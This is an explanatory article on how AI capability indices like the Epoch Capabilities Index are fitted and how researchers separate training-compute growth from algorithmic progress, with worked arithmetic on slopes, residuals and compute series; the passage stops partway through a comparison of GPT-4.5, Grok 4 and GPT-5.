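# Separating Compute Growth from Algorithmic Progress in AI Capability Indices

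## What capability indices and effective compute measure

A capability index is a scale that gives each AI model a single score, calculated from the model's results on many tests. It lets researchers compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though nobody ran the same tests on both. The models are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the scores of the best ones have risen every year. Developers have used far more computation to train each new generation, and they have also found ways to get more out of the same amount. "Effective compute" combines these two sources of improvement. It expresses a gain in score as the extra computation needed to produce that gain with an unchanged training method. Researchers who subtract the growth in actual computation from the growth in effective compute usually call the remainder algorithmic progress.

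### Fitting an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A benchmark distinguishes between models only when its difficulty is close to their ability, because weak models all score about 0% on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, finds that scores on a benchmark tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years.

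Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

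$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. This curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that flattens out near 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

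An index can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI has published scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K and has no score on the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, and has no score on GSM8K. The first version of GPT-4 connects the two models because it scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o mini also connects them, with scores of 91% and 7%. The fit uses results like these to estimate how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K, and can then place Llama 2-70B at about 117 and GPT-5 at 150. A score as extreme as 1% or 92% carries little information on its own, because a wide range of capabilities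 would produce nearly the same score, so the method needs many such links.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the index's current size as 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023.

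Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and it rescales tests with known faulty questions so that a perfect model could reach 100%. For models tested at several settings, such as more or less time to think, it keeps the highest score on each benchmark.

### Reading the scale

The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would not change the predicted scores, so the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead scales the ECI using two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says on the index's page that it may revisit these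 anchors.

In the paper's capability units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, or about 24 points per unit. The rate varies between pairs of models because the paper and the current index use different data and fitting methods. For example, it is about 29 points per unit between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The ECI scale is linear only in the sense that one extra point adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. A rise from 100 to 110 should therefore, in theory, be as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. As with chess ratings, ratios of scores are not meaningful, so a model at 150 cannot be called 15% more capable than one at 130. Other measures need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, each 5-point gain corresponded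 to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete about half the time.

Epoch AI fits the index using only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computation. This matters for separating compute growth from algorithmic progress, because if the index already assumed that larger training runs produce better models, any estimate of the return on larger runs based on it would partly reflect that assumption. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly over time, and also roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, although the fit assumed neither pattern.

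The scores are estimates, and some are imprecise. The two anchor models have no margin of error because the scale fixes their scores, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, the first GPT-4 scores about 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162 (159 to 166). The intervals are much wider for small, older models such as LLaMA-7B, from 2023, which scores 96 (86 to 103). This is inconvenient because small open models like this one are among the few whose training compute outsiders know.

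Scores also change when Epoch AI reruns the fit with new data. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, and for many models they are. But the score of Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, rose from about 135 in an early table to nearly 141 in the 2026 table, after Epoch AI had added many benchmarks. Epoch AI measures gains of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, so this revision equals about five months of progress.

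Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity, though it cannot describe everything a model does. To see how much information it leaves out, they predicted each benchmark score from the fitted numbers. The predictions explained about 80% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors differed by developer. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that concentrates on skills with many benchmarks can therefore gain more on the index than one that concentrates on skills with few, even without training for particular tests.

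### From training compute to effective compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. For a language model, this is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approximation from earlier work. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

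Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.7 OOMs a year means multiplying by about five each year, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training covers everything that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, depend heavily on post-training. A full count of training compute would include both stages, but the approximation above covers only pre-training. The approximation also leaves out inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers a question. Because the ECI takes each model's best score across settings, a model can score higher by using more inference compute,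 even if its training compute stays the same.

For some models, the developer publishes enough detail for anyone to calculate the training compute. A model is closed if its developer withholds the weights (the trained values of the parameters) or the training compute. Many of the highest-scoring models, including GPT-5, are closed, and outsiders have to estimate their training compute.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for the quality of the recipe, meaning the combination of algorithms and data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and it scores 140 on a capability index. A year later, a better recipe reaches 140 with a third of the compute. If the developer now uses the better recipe with the full 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model should be as good as one trained with the old recipe and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore tripled with no change in training compute.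 This assumes that the saving observed in the smaller run carries over in full to the larger one. Epoch AI, in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, draws the assumption as two parallel lines on a chart of capability against compute, and warns that the picture is oversimplified.

Measuring algorithmic progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is an older idea than the capability index. Ho and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, credit it to studies of image recognition. In one of these, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The 2024 paper did something similar for language models, using how well they predicted passages of Wikipedia and other standard text. On that definition, an algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same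 result with half the compute. A capability index replaces the fixed target with a scale that runs from the weakest models to the strongest, so models can still be compared after they outgrow one test.

By definition, growth in effective compute equals growth in training compute times growth in efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much compute as the year before and its recipe is three times as efficient, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. In orders of magnitude, the two factors add (0.7 plus 0.48, or about 1.2), which is why researchers speak of subtracting compute growth from the total.

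Nobody observes the efficiency of closed models directly, so analysts infer its growth. They first estimate the growth in effective compute from the index, using the number of points that an unchanged recipe gains from a given increase in training compute. They then divide by the growth in training compute. The result is the estimated gain in efficiency, and errors in either growth figure carry over into it. If the developer in the example had really used 7.5 times as much compute, and the fifteenfold total were still correct, the efficiency gain would be twofold, not threefold. The estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's newsletter prefers the name software progress.

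Forecasters want to separate compute growth from algorithmic progress to estimate how much progress would continue if training compute grew more slowly, which Ho and colleagues raise as a risk to their own projection. The split matters to regulators because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP. If efficiency triples in a year, a model just under the limit can match one that would have needed three times the limit a year earlier. Epoch AI's newsletter warns that if these gains are easy to copy, then soon after the best models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices could afford to train such models themselves. The split also matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Automated researchers could find better recipes without waiting for new data centres, so rapid self-improvement is more plausible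 if efficiency gains are large and don't depend on compute growth. If most efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, the supply of compute would still limit the pace.

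## How the subtraction is done

The calculation rests on one equation. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's index score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, and that a better recipe adds the same amount to the score at every level of compute:

$$C = k\,\ln F + b$$

Here $C$ is the model's score, $F$ is its training compute in FLOP, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $b$ stands for the quality of the recipe. The slope $k$ is the number of units the score rises when a developer multiplies training compute by *e* (about 2.72), an increase called an e-fold, and changes nothing else. A tenfold increase is about 2.3 e-folds, so with the same recipe it raises the score by about $2.3k$ units.

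### From scores to growth rates

Writing $\Delta$ for the change in the best models over a year, the equation becomes

$$\Delta C = k\,\Delta\ln F + \Delta b$$

and dividing everything by $k$ gives

$$\frac{\Delta C}{k} = \Delta\ln F + \frac{\Delta b}{k}$$

The left side is the growth in effective compute. Subtracting $\Delta\ln F$, the growth in training compute, leaves the residual, $\Delta b/k$. All three terms are in e-folds, so exponentiating each gives a yearly factor, and the factors for training compute and the residual multiply to give the factor for effective compute.

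Suppose $k$ is 0.2 and the best score rises by 0.4 units in a year in which training compute grows fourfold. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives 2 e-folds, so effective compute has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Dividing this by the fourfold growth in training compute leaves a factor of about 1.85, so the new recipe reaches any given score with a little over half the compute the old one needed.

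Calculating $b$ for each model gives the same answer. If the older model scored 1.40 with 10²⁴ FLOP, its $b$ is about −9.65. The newer one scores 1.80 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its $b$ is about −9.53. The difference of 0.12 units, divided by 0.2, is 0.61 e-folds, and $e^{0.61}$ is again about 1.85. Only the change in $b$ has a practical meaning, because $b$ itself is the score that the equation would give to a model trained with a single operation.

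$\Delta C$ is measured in index units and $k$ in index units per e-fold, so the units cancel and $\Delta C/k$ is a number of e-folds, whichever benchmark or model sets the scale. An analyst should get the same residual using the paper's capability units or ECI points, as long as the slope and the yearly rise are on the same scale.

The calculation uses the slope $k$, which describes how capability changes as compute increases, to express an improvement in the recipe as compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works if training compute and algorithmic efficiency affect capability only through their product. A 1% gain in efficiency then has the same effect as a 1% gain in compute. If some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, $k$ changes from one recipe to the next, and it becomes harder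 to separate compute growth from algorithmic progress.

Economists have done a similar subtraction, called growth accounting, for decades. Following Robert Solow's 1957 work, they subtract the growth that capital and labour can explain from the growth of an economy's output, and attribute the remainder, known as the Solow residual, to technical change. Cunningham and colleagues also treat algorithmic efficiency as the stock of technology in a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Both the Solow residual and the residual in AI contain everything that the measured inputs miss, including errors in measuring them. The two methods differ in where the weights come from. Economists usually weight capital and labour by their shares of national income, which statistical agencies publish. There are no such accounts for $k$, so researchers have to infer it from the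 models themselves.

### Estimating the slope

To measure $k$, researchers need models trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. Developers sometimes release such models together as a family of different sizes. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3.1 (July 2024). For each family they plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute and fitted a straight line. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They weighted the families equally because they counted four models in each, and the average was 0.168.

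At that slope, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units, slightly less than the 0.41-unit gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) in the paper's scores.

Ho and colleagues then used the average slope to calculate $b$ for other models with a figure for training compute. They kept only models that had the highest index score at release, and excluded distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The compute of a distilled model's final training run does not reflect the other model's contribution. Among the remaining models, $b$ rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by the slope, 0.168, gives 1.77 e-folds a year, and $e^{1.77}$ is about 5.9. Ho and colleagues concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

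They also express the result as a gain at constant compute. A developer who used the same training compute every year but adopted each year's best recipes would gain about 0.3 units a year. The best scores in their data rose by 0.55 units a year, so recipes account for slightly more than half of the rise.

The estimate of 6x has a range of 1x to 50x, which Ho and colleagues obtained by repeating the calculation with each family's own slope. The Llama 2 slope gives 4x (95% interval 1x to 10x), the LLaMA slope gives 5x (2x to 10x), and the Llama 3.1 slope gives 20x (7x to 50x). The differences are this large because the slope enters the calculation twice. With a lower slope, extra compute explains less of the rise in scores, so more of the rise goes into $b$. The value of $b$ is 0.40 units a year with the Llama 3.1 slope and 0.26 with the Llama 2 slope. A lower slope also makes each unit of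 $b$ equivalent to more compute.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1 but could not explain it. If Meta had distilled the smaller models, their scores would be unusually high for their compute and the slope would be lower, but as far as the researchers know, Meta did not distill them. They kept the family in the average because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

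Ho and colleagues got a higher estimate when they followed the models with the highest $b$ at each date, meaning those that achieved the most for their compute, instead of the models with the highest scores. On this "frontier of algorithmic quality" the yearly gain is about 9x, with estimates from 3x to 40x. The highest-scoring models often score well partly because they used a very large amount of compute, so they may not have the most efficient recipe of their time.

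### Subtracting compute growth from the index

Ho and colleagues estimated the rise in $b$ directly. The subtraction instead starts from the yearly rise in the index. The best models gained 0.55 units a year. Dividing that by 0.168 gives 3.27 e-folds, so effective compute grew about 26x a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of regularly updated estimates, gives training compute growth of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the largest and most advanced of their time. Dividing 26 by 5 leaves about 5x a year for the recipe, close to the 6x that Ho and colleagues found. The difference comes mainly from compute growth. If recipes added 0.297 of the 0.55 units, compute added the other 0.253, which at a slope of 0.168 corresponds to growth of about 4.5x a year. This comparison is approximate because $b$ is available only for models with a compute estimate, while the 0.55 figure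 covers every model that set a record on the index.

The table repeats the subtraction with each slope. The last row uses 0.22, the slope Ho and colleagues obtained from all models with compute estimates. Apart from their own estimates in the last column, the results are arithmetic from the figures above.

| Slope taken from | *k* | Growth in effective compute | Left after 5x growth in training compute | Share of the index's rise due to recipes | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
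|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 20x | 65% | 20x |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 26x | 5x | 51% | 6x |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21x | 4x | 47% | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3x | 41% | 4x |
| All models | 0.22 | 12x | 2.4x | 36% | 2.7x |

The two methods agree to within about 25% in every row. Both use the same slope and largely the same scores, so their agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent but provides little evidence that the slope is right.

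The share of the rise due to recipes varies much less than the yearly factor does. Between the top and bottom rows, the factor falls from 20x to 2.4x, while the share falls from 65% to 36%. The yearly factor is an exponential of the residual, so it magnifies any disagreement about the slope. Some forecasters therefore prefer to quote the share. In the LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli gives a best guess of 55% for software, which is 6.3x a year if compute grows by 4.5x. The post also reports an informal estimate of about 50% from Anson Ho, the benchmark paper's lead author.

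Researchers can also use the equation to calculate the growth in effective compute from its inputs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5x for the computation that a dollar buys, 2.5x for spending on hardware and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25x, which they round down to 10x as a conservative estimate. They take the efficiency figure from earlier studies of image and language models, so their method does not use the index.

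At a slope of 0.168, growth of 10x a year would raise the index by about 0.39 units a year, but the best models gained 0.55. Either effective compute has grown faster than 10x a year, or each tenfold increase raises the index by more than the Llama families suggest. For growth of 10x a year to match the observed gain, the slope would have to be about 0.24. Genewein and colleagues say the true rate may be higher than 10x, and mention the 6x estimate for efficiency among the higher figures.

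### Other ways to fit the equation

Three families of four models are a small basis for such an important number, so Ho and colleagues tried several alternatives, each of which solves one problem but introduces another.

They first fitted a single line through all the models with compute estimates, whatever their recipe. The slope rose to 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), and the interval is narrow because many more models contribute to it. The yearly efficiency gain fell to 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) for the models with the highest scores, and to 3.5x (2.6x to 4.8x) for those with the highest $b$.

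This approach tends to underestimate algorithmic progress, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so fitting one line through old and new models attributes some of the improvement in recipes to compute. In an extreme case, the dataset contains only the best model of each year, compute grows 5x a year, the true slope is 0.168 units per e-fold of compute, and recipes add 0.297 units a year. The score then rises by 0.57 units a year while compute grows by 1.6 e-folds, so the fitted slope is about 0.35, and subtracting compute growth leaves nothing for recipes. The real dataset contains models of many sizes from each period, which is probably why the bias is much smaller there.

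Ho and colleagues' second alternative was to include the distilled models they had left out. They could not be sure they had excluded the right ones, because developers often don't disclose distillation, and even a record-setting model may have learned partly from a larger one. This change added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The average slope fell only from 0.168 to 0.1625, and the estimate fell from about 6x to about 5x a year.

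This change would raise the estimate only if distillation became more common or more effective over time. Distilled models look efficient for their compute, but if they are about equally common throughout the period, they raise $b$ by a similar amount at every date and leave its yearly rise almost unchanged. The 95% interval for the yearly rise in $b$ runs from 0.0 to 0.5 units, so the move from 6x to 5x is too small to interpret.

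The third alternative was a regression, a statistical fit that estimates the effects of compute and release date at the same time:

$$C = k\,\ln F + b\,(Y - Y_0)$$

$Y$ is a model's release date and $Y_0$ the earliest date in the data, so $b$ is now the score's yearly gain at constant compute. The regression estimated this gain at 0.37 units a year and the efficiency improvement at about 20x a year, with an interval from 7x to 40x. Together these imply a slope of about 0.12, the same as for Llama 3.1 alone.

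The regression tends to overestimate the residual. As before, compute and release date rise together, so many ways of dividing the credit between them fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues trust the regression less than the families for this reason. Measurement error may explain why the credit goes to the date. Release dates are exact, but many compute figures are estimates, and random errors in a variable usually pull its estimated effect towards zero. That would make the compute slope too low and leave too large a residual.

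The regression also assumes that every developer has equally good recipes at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that he made this assumption in an earlier paper and that it is clearly false, since some developers have better algorithms and data than others. He reports an argument by METR researcher Parker Whitfill that the error could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the earlier paper's estimate. Comparing models within one family avoids this problem, because a single developer trained all of them.

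The estimates from these methods follow the slope almost exactly, from 2.7x a year at a slope of 0.22 to 20x a year at about 0.12. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. This method requires no slope but leaves very few models to compare.

### Converting the slope to ECI points

Most current figures for AI progress are in ECI points, so the slope has to be on that scale too. The rate of about 24 points per unit depends on using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the lower anchor. The October 2024 version scores 1.97 in the paper. With that version as the anchor, the 20 points up to GPT-5 would span 0.68 units, a rate of about 29 points per unit.

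Epoch AI lists the October version at 134.3, not 130, so 24 points per unit is the better figure. The longer gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a similar rate of about 23. The higher rate is still worth keeping because it fits some other pairs of models.

A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.39 of the paper's units, or about 9 ECI points at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one. These conversions are rough because they apply the slope from a 2025 fit to an index that Epoch AI has since refitted with more benchmarks.

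The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing that by the points per tenfold increase (9.2 or 11.4 before rounding) gives 1.5 or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which is effective compute growth of about 33x or 17x. Subtracting 0.7 OOMs for the fivefold growth in training compute leaves roughly 0.8 or 0.5 OOMs. The recipe has therefore become about 3x to 7x more efficient each year, a range that includes the 5x calculated from the paper's own units.

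Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper slope. They describe Epoch AI's work as implying about 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase. The all-models slope of 0.22 gives a similar figure, about 6.4 points per e-fold at 29 points per unit. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a rise of 14 points a year implies effective compute growth of only 8.6x, and dividing by 5 leaves about 1.7x a year for the recipe.

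One model family in Epoch AI's current table, Llama 2, supports a slope this steep. Llama 2-70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2-7B, so if Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the larger model used about ten times the compute. The two models score 113.6 and 98.4, a gap of 15 points. The paper's slope for Llama 2, converted at 24 points per unit, would predict a gap of only 11. The current index seems to spread weak models further apart than the paper did, so a conversion rate taken from strong models may not suit the small open models used to estimate the slope. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the 90% intervals for the two scores are more than ten points wide.

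For a given growth in compute and rise in the index, the choice of slope determines the residual efficiency gain. Cunningham and colleagues combine their slope of 6.5 with an efficiency gain of 3x a year, taken from an earlier study. If training compute also grows by 5x a year, effective compute grows by 15x, or 2.7 e-folds, and the index should rise by about 17.6 points a year, a quarter more than the 14 points Epoch AI measures. Matching the measured rise would require a smaller efficiency gain or, if the gain is kept at 3x, a slope closer to 5.

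The combination affects their main result, which concerns whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. The answer depends on how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and the slope. They assume that efficiency and research effort both grow by 3x a year, which sets the response of efficiency to effort at 1. With a slope of 6.5, progress then becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5).

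They roughly estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. If efficiency grew by only 1.7x a year, as the subtraction implies at their slope, the response of efficiency to effort would be about 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31%, so their conclusion that the feedback is currently too weak would hold by a wider margin. They stress that the calibration is very rough and that the effect of AI on research productivity has been increasing.

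### Where the uncertainty comes from

All three inputs to the subtraction are uncertain, but they do not contribute equally to the uncertainty in the result. Changing one input at a time from the paper's central figures shows how much each matters. Those figures are a rise of 0.55 units a year, a slope of 0.168 and compute growth of 5x, which leave 5.3x before rounding.

| Input changed | Range | Residual per year |
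|---|---|---|
| Slope *k* | 0.20 to 0.12 | 3x to 20x |
| Yearly rise in the index | 0.45 to 0.67 units | 3x to 11x |
| Growth in training compute | 5x to 4x | 5.3x to 6.6x |

The range for the index is Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise. The range for compute runs from roughly 4x a year, which Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs over the past decade, to the 5x on Epoch AI's page. The slope produces the widest spread, even though the range here covers only the three Llama families. Adding the all-models slope would lower the bottom of the range to 2.4x.

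Because the residual is calculated with an exponential, small errors in the slope $k$ can change it substantially. Lowering $k$ by 10% raises the residual from 5.3x to 7.6x, and raising $k$ by 10% lowers it to 3.9x. Errors in either direction are easy to make with four models per family, particularly when the smallest models have the least certain scores.

Another problem is that the Llama slope must be extrapolated to apply to current models. The largest model in the three families, Llama 3.1-405B, scores 129 on the ECI, while the best models of 2026 score above 160. Extrapolating assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds as many points at 160 as it did below 130. Cunningham and colleagues consider this reasonable because capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude, but they note that the evidence needs updating for models released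 since 2024.

If a tenfold increase in compute added 20 ECI points, growth of 0.7 OOMs a year would explain the full 14 points, leaving no residual to attribute to a better recipe. The steepest slope above, 15 points, still leaves some improvement in the recipe, though much less than the 6x that Ho and colleagues report. In the newsletter, Ho's best guess is now about 10x a year for all training compute, including post-training (80% interval: 2x to 50x).

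The table covers only a narrow range of estimates for compute growth, which is why this estimate seems to matter least. If the developers of the highest-scoring models had increased training compute by only 2x a year, the same rise in the index would leave an efficiency gain of about 13x.

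## Which growth in compute to subtract

Even if every developer published the exact training compute of every model, an analyst would still have to decide which compute to count. Training compute has grown by 5x a year for the largest runs and by about 4.5x a year for the models that led the index, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown by 2.5x a year. All three are called compute growth, but subtracting each one leaves a different residual.

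### Three growth rates

Epoch AI bases its figure of 5x a year on the language models with the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* starts with a database of notable AI models, keeps those that work with language, and then keeps those that ranked in the top five by training compute when they came out, regardless of benchmark scores. Training compute along this trend has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the 90% interval for the yearly rate is 4x to 6x.

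Training compute has grown at similar rates in other groups of large or notable models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4x to 5x a year for notable models of all kinds, frontier models, top language models and the top models within leading companies. Epoch AI's figure for all notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year.

Nobody has published a comparable series for the models that led the index. The 4.5x figure follows from the numbers in Ho et al. at their average slope, and the paper's other slopes give 3.5x to 4.7x. These estimates are weak evidence about compute because the calculation assumes the slope that the subtraction depends on.

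The chip series measures hardware sales. In *Data on AI Chip Sales* (2025), Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman estimate sales of the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, most of which the companies do not disclose. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works from the company's revenue and estimated chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips, its two recent generations, by October 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on each chip's specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The total sold each quarter has grown by 2.5x a year since 2024, after growth of roughly 6x in 2023.

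The table subtracts each rate from the same growth in effective compute, 26x a year, which follows from a rise of 0.55 units and a slope of 0.168.

| Series | Yearly growth | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Top five language models by training compute | 5x | 5.3x |
| Models that led the index (implied) | 4.5x | 5.9x |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | 10.6x |

The chip series is the wrong one to subtract, because most of those chips never train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, image and video models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

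Developers have also trained for longer. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used for a frontier run has grown by about 2.4x a year, so 5x annual growth in total operations implies that runs have lengthened by roughly 2x a year. Subtracting 2.5x would count gains from longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips as algorithmic progress.

Chip sales are more useful for forecasting. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow their compute 33% faster than the total, and hold about 80% after five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production, so the growth to subtract would fall towards the chip figure.

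### Large models and leading models

The equation $C = k\ln F + b$ describes one model at a time, so the yearly rises in $C$ and $\ln F$ have to come from the same models. Dividing the index's rise by the slope and then subtracting Epoch AI's 5x mixes two groups, because the index's rise comes from the models with the best scores and the 5x comes from the models with the most compute. If the best-scoring models increased their compute more slowly than the largest ones, the calculation subtracts too much and understates the improvement in recipes.

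After GPT-4, developers probably increased the training compute of their best models by less than 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the following two and a half years, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Some models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing developers.

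Comparing GPT-4 with o3 shows the size of the error. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 in the paper's capability units, and o3, from April 2025, scores 2.51. At a slope of 0.168, the gap of 0.91 units corresponds to a 225-fold increase in effective compute. If o3 used at most three times GPT-4's compute, better recipes account for at least a 75-fold increase in 25 months, or about 8x a year. Subtracting compute growth of 5x a year instead attributes only 2.7x a year to better recipes.

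GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, leads to a very different estimate. According to tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. It scores 2.09, which is 0.49 units above GPT-4, and a tenfold increase in compute should add 0.39 with no change in recipe. The remaining 0.10 units correspond to an improvement in the recipe of about 1.4x a year. tmychow reaches a similar conclusion by fitting the relationship between compute and benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models and extending it to GPT-4.5, which did as well as the trend predicted or better.

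The residual between GPT-4 and its successors is about 1.4x a year along the path of larger pre-training runs and 8x along the path of better scores. Both figures rest on one pair of models and an uncertain slope. The 8x figure also includes gains from reinforcement learning and from o3 writing long chains of reasoning before it answers, which not everyone would call algorithmic progress.

The figure of 4.5x for models that led the index is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that most of them stayed below three times GPT-4's compute. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues could calculate $b$ only for models with a compute estimate, which leaves out many closed models. Another is that GPT-4 was unusually large and capable for early 2023, so growth measured from it looks slower than growth along a line through all the record-setters.

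### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5

A comparison can be badly misleading when the largest run and the best score belong to different models, as with three models from 2025. The scores come from Ho and colleagues, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.09 | More than GPT-5 |
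| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 2.51 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 2.65 | About a fifth of Grok 4's |

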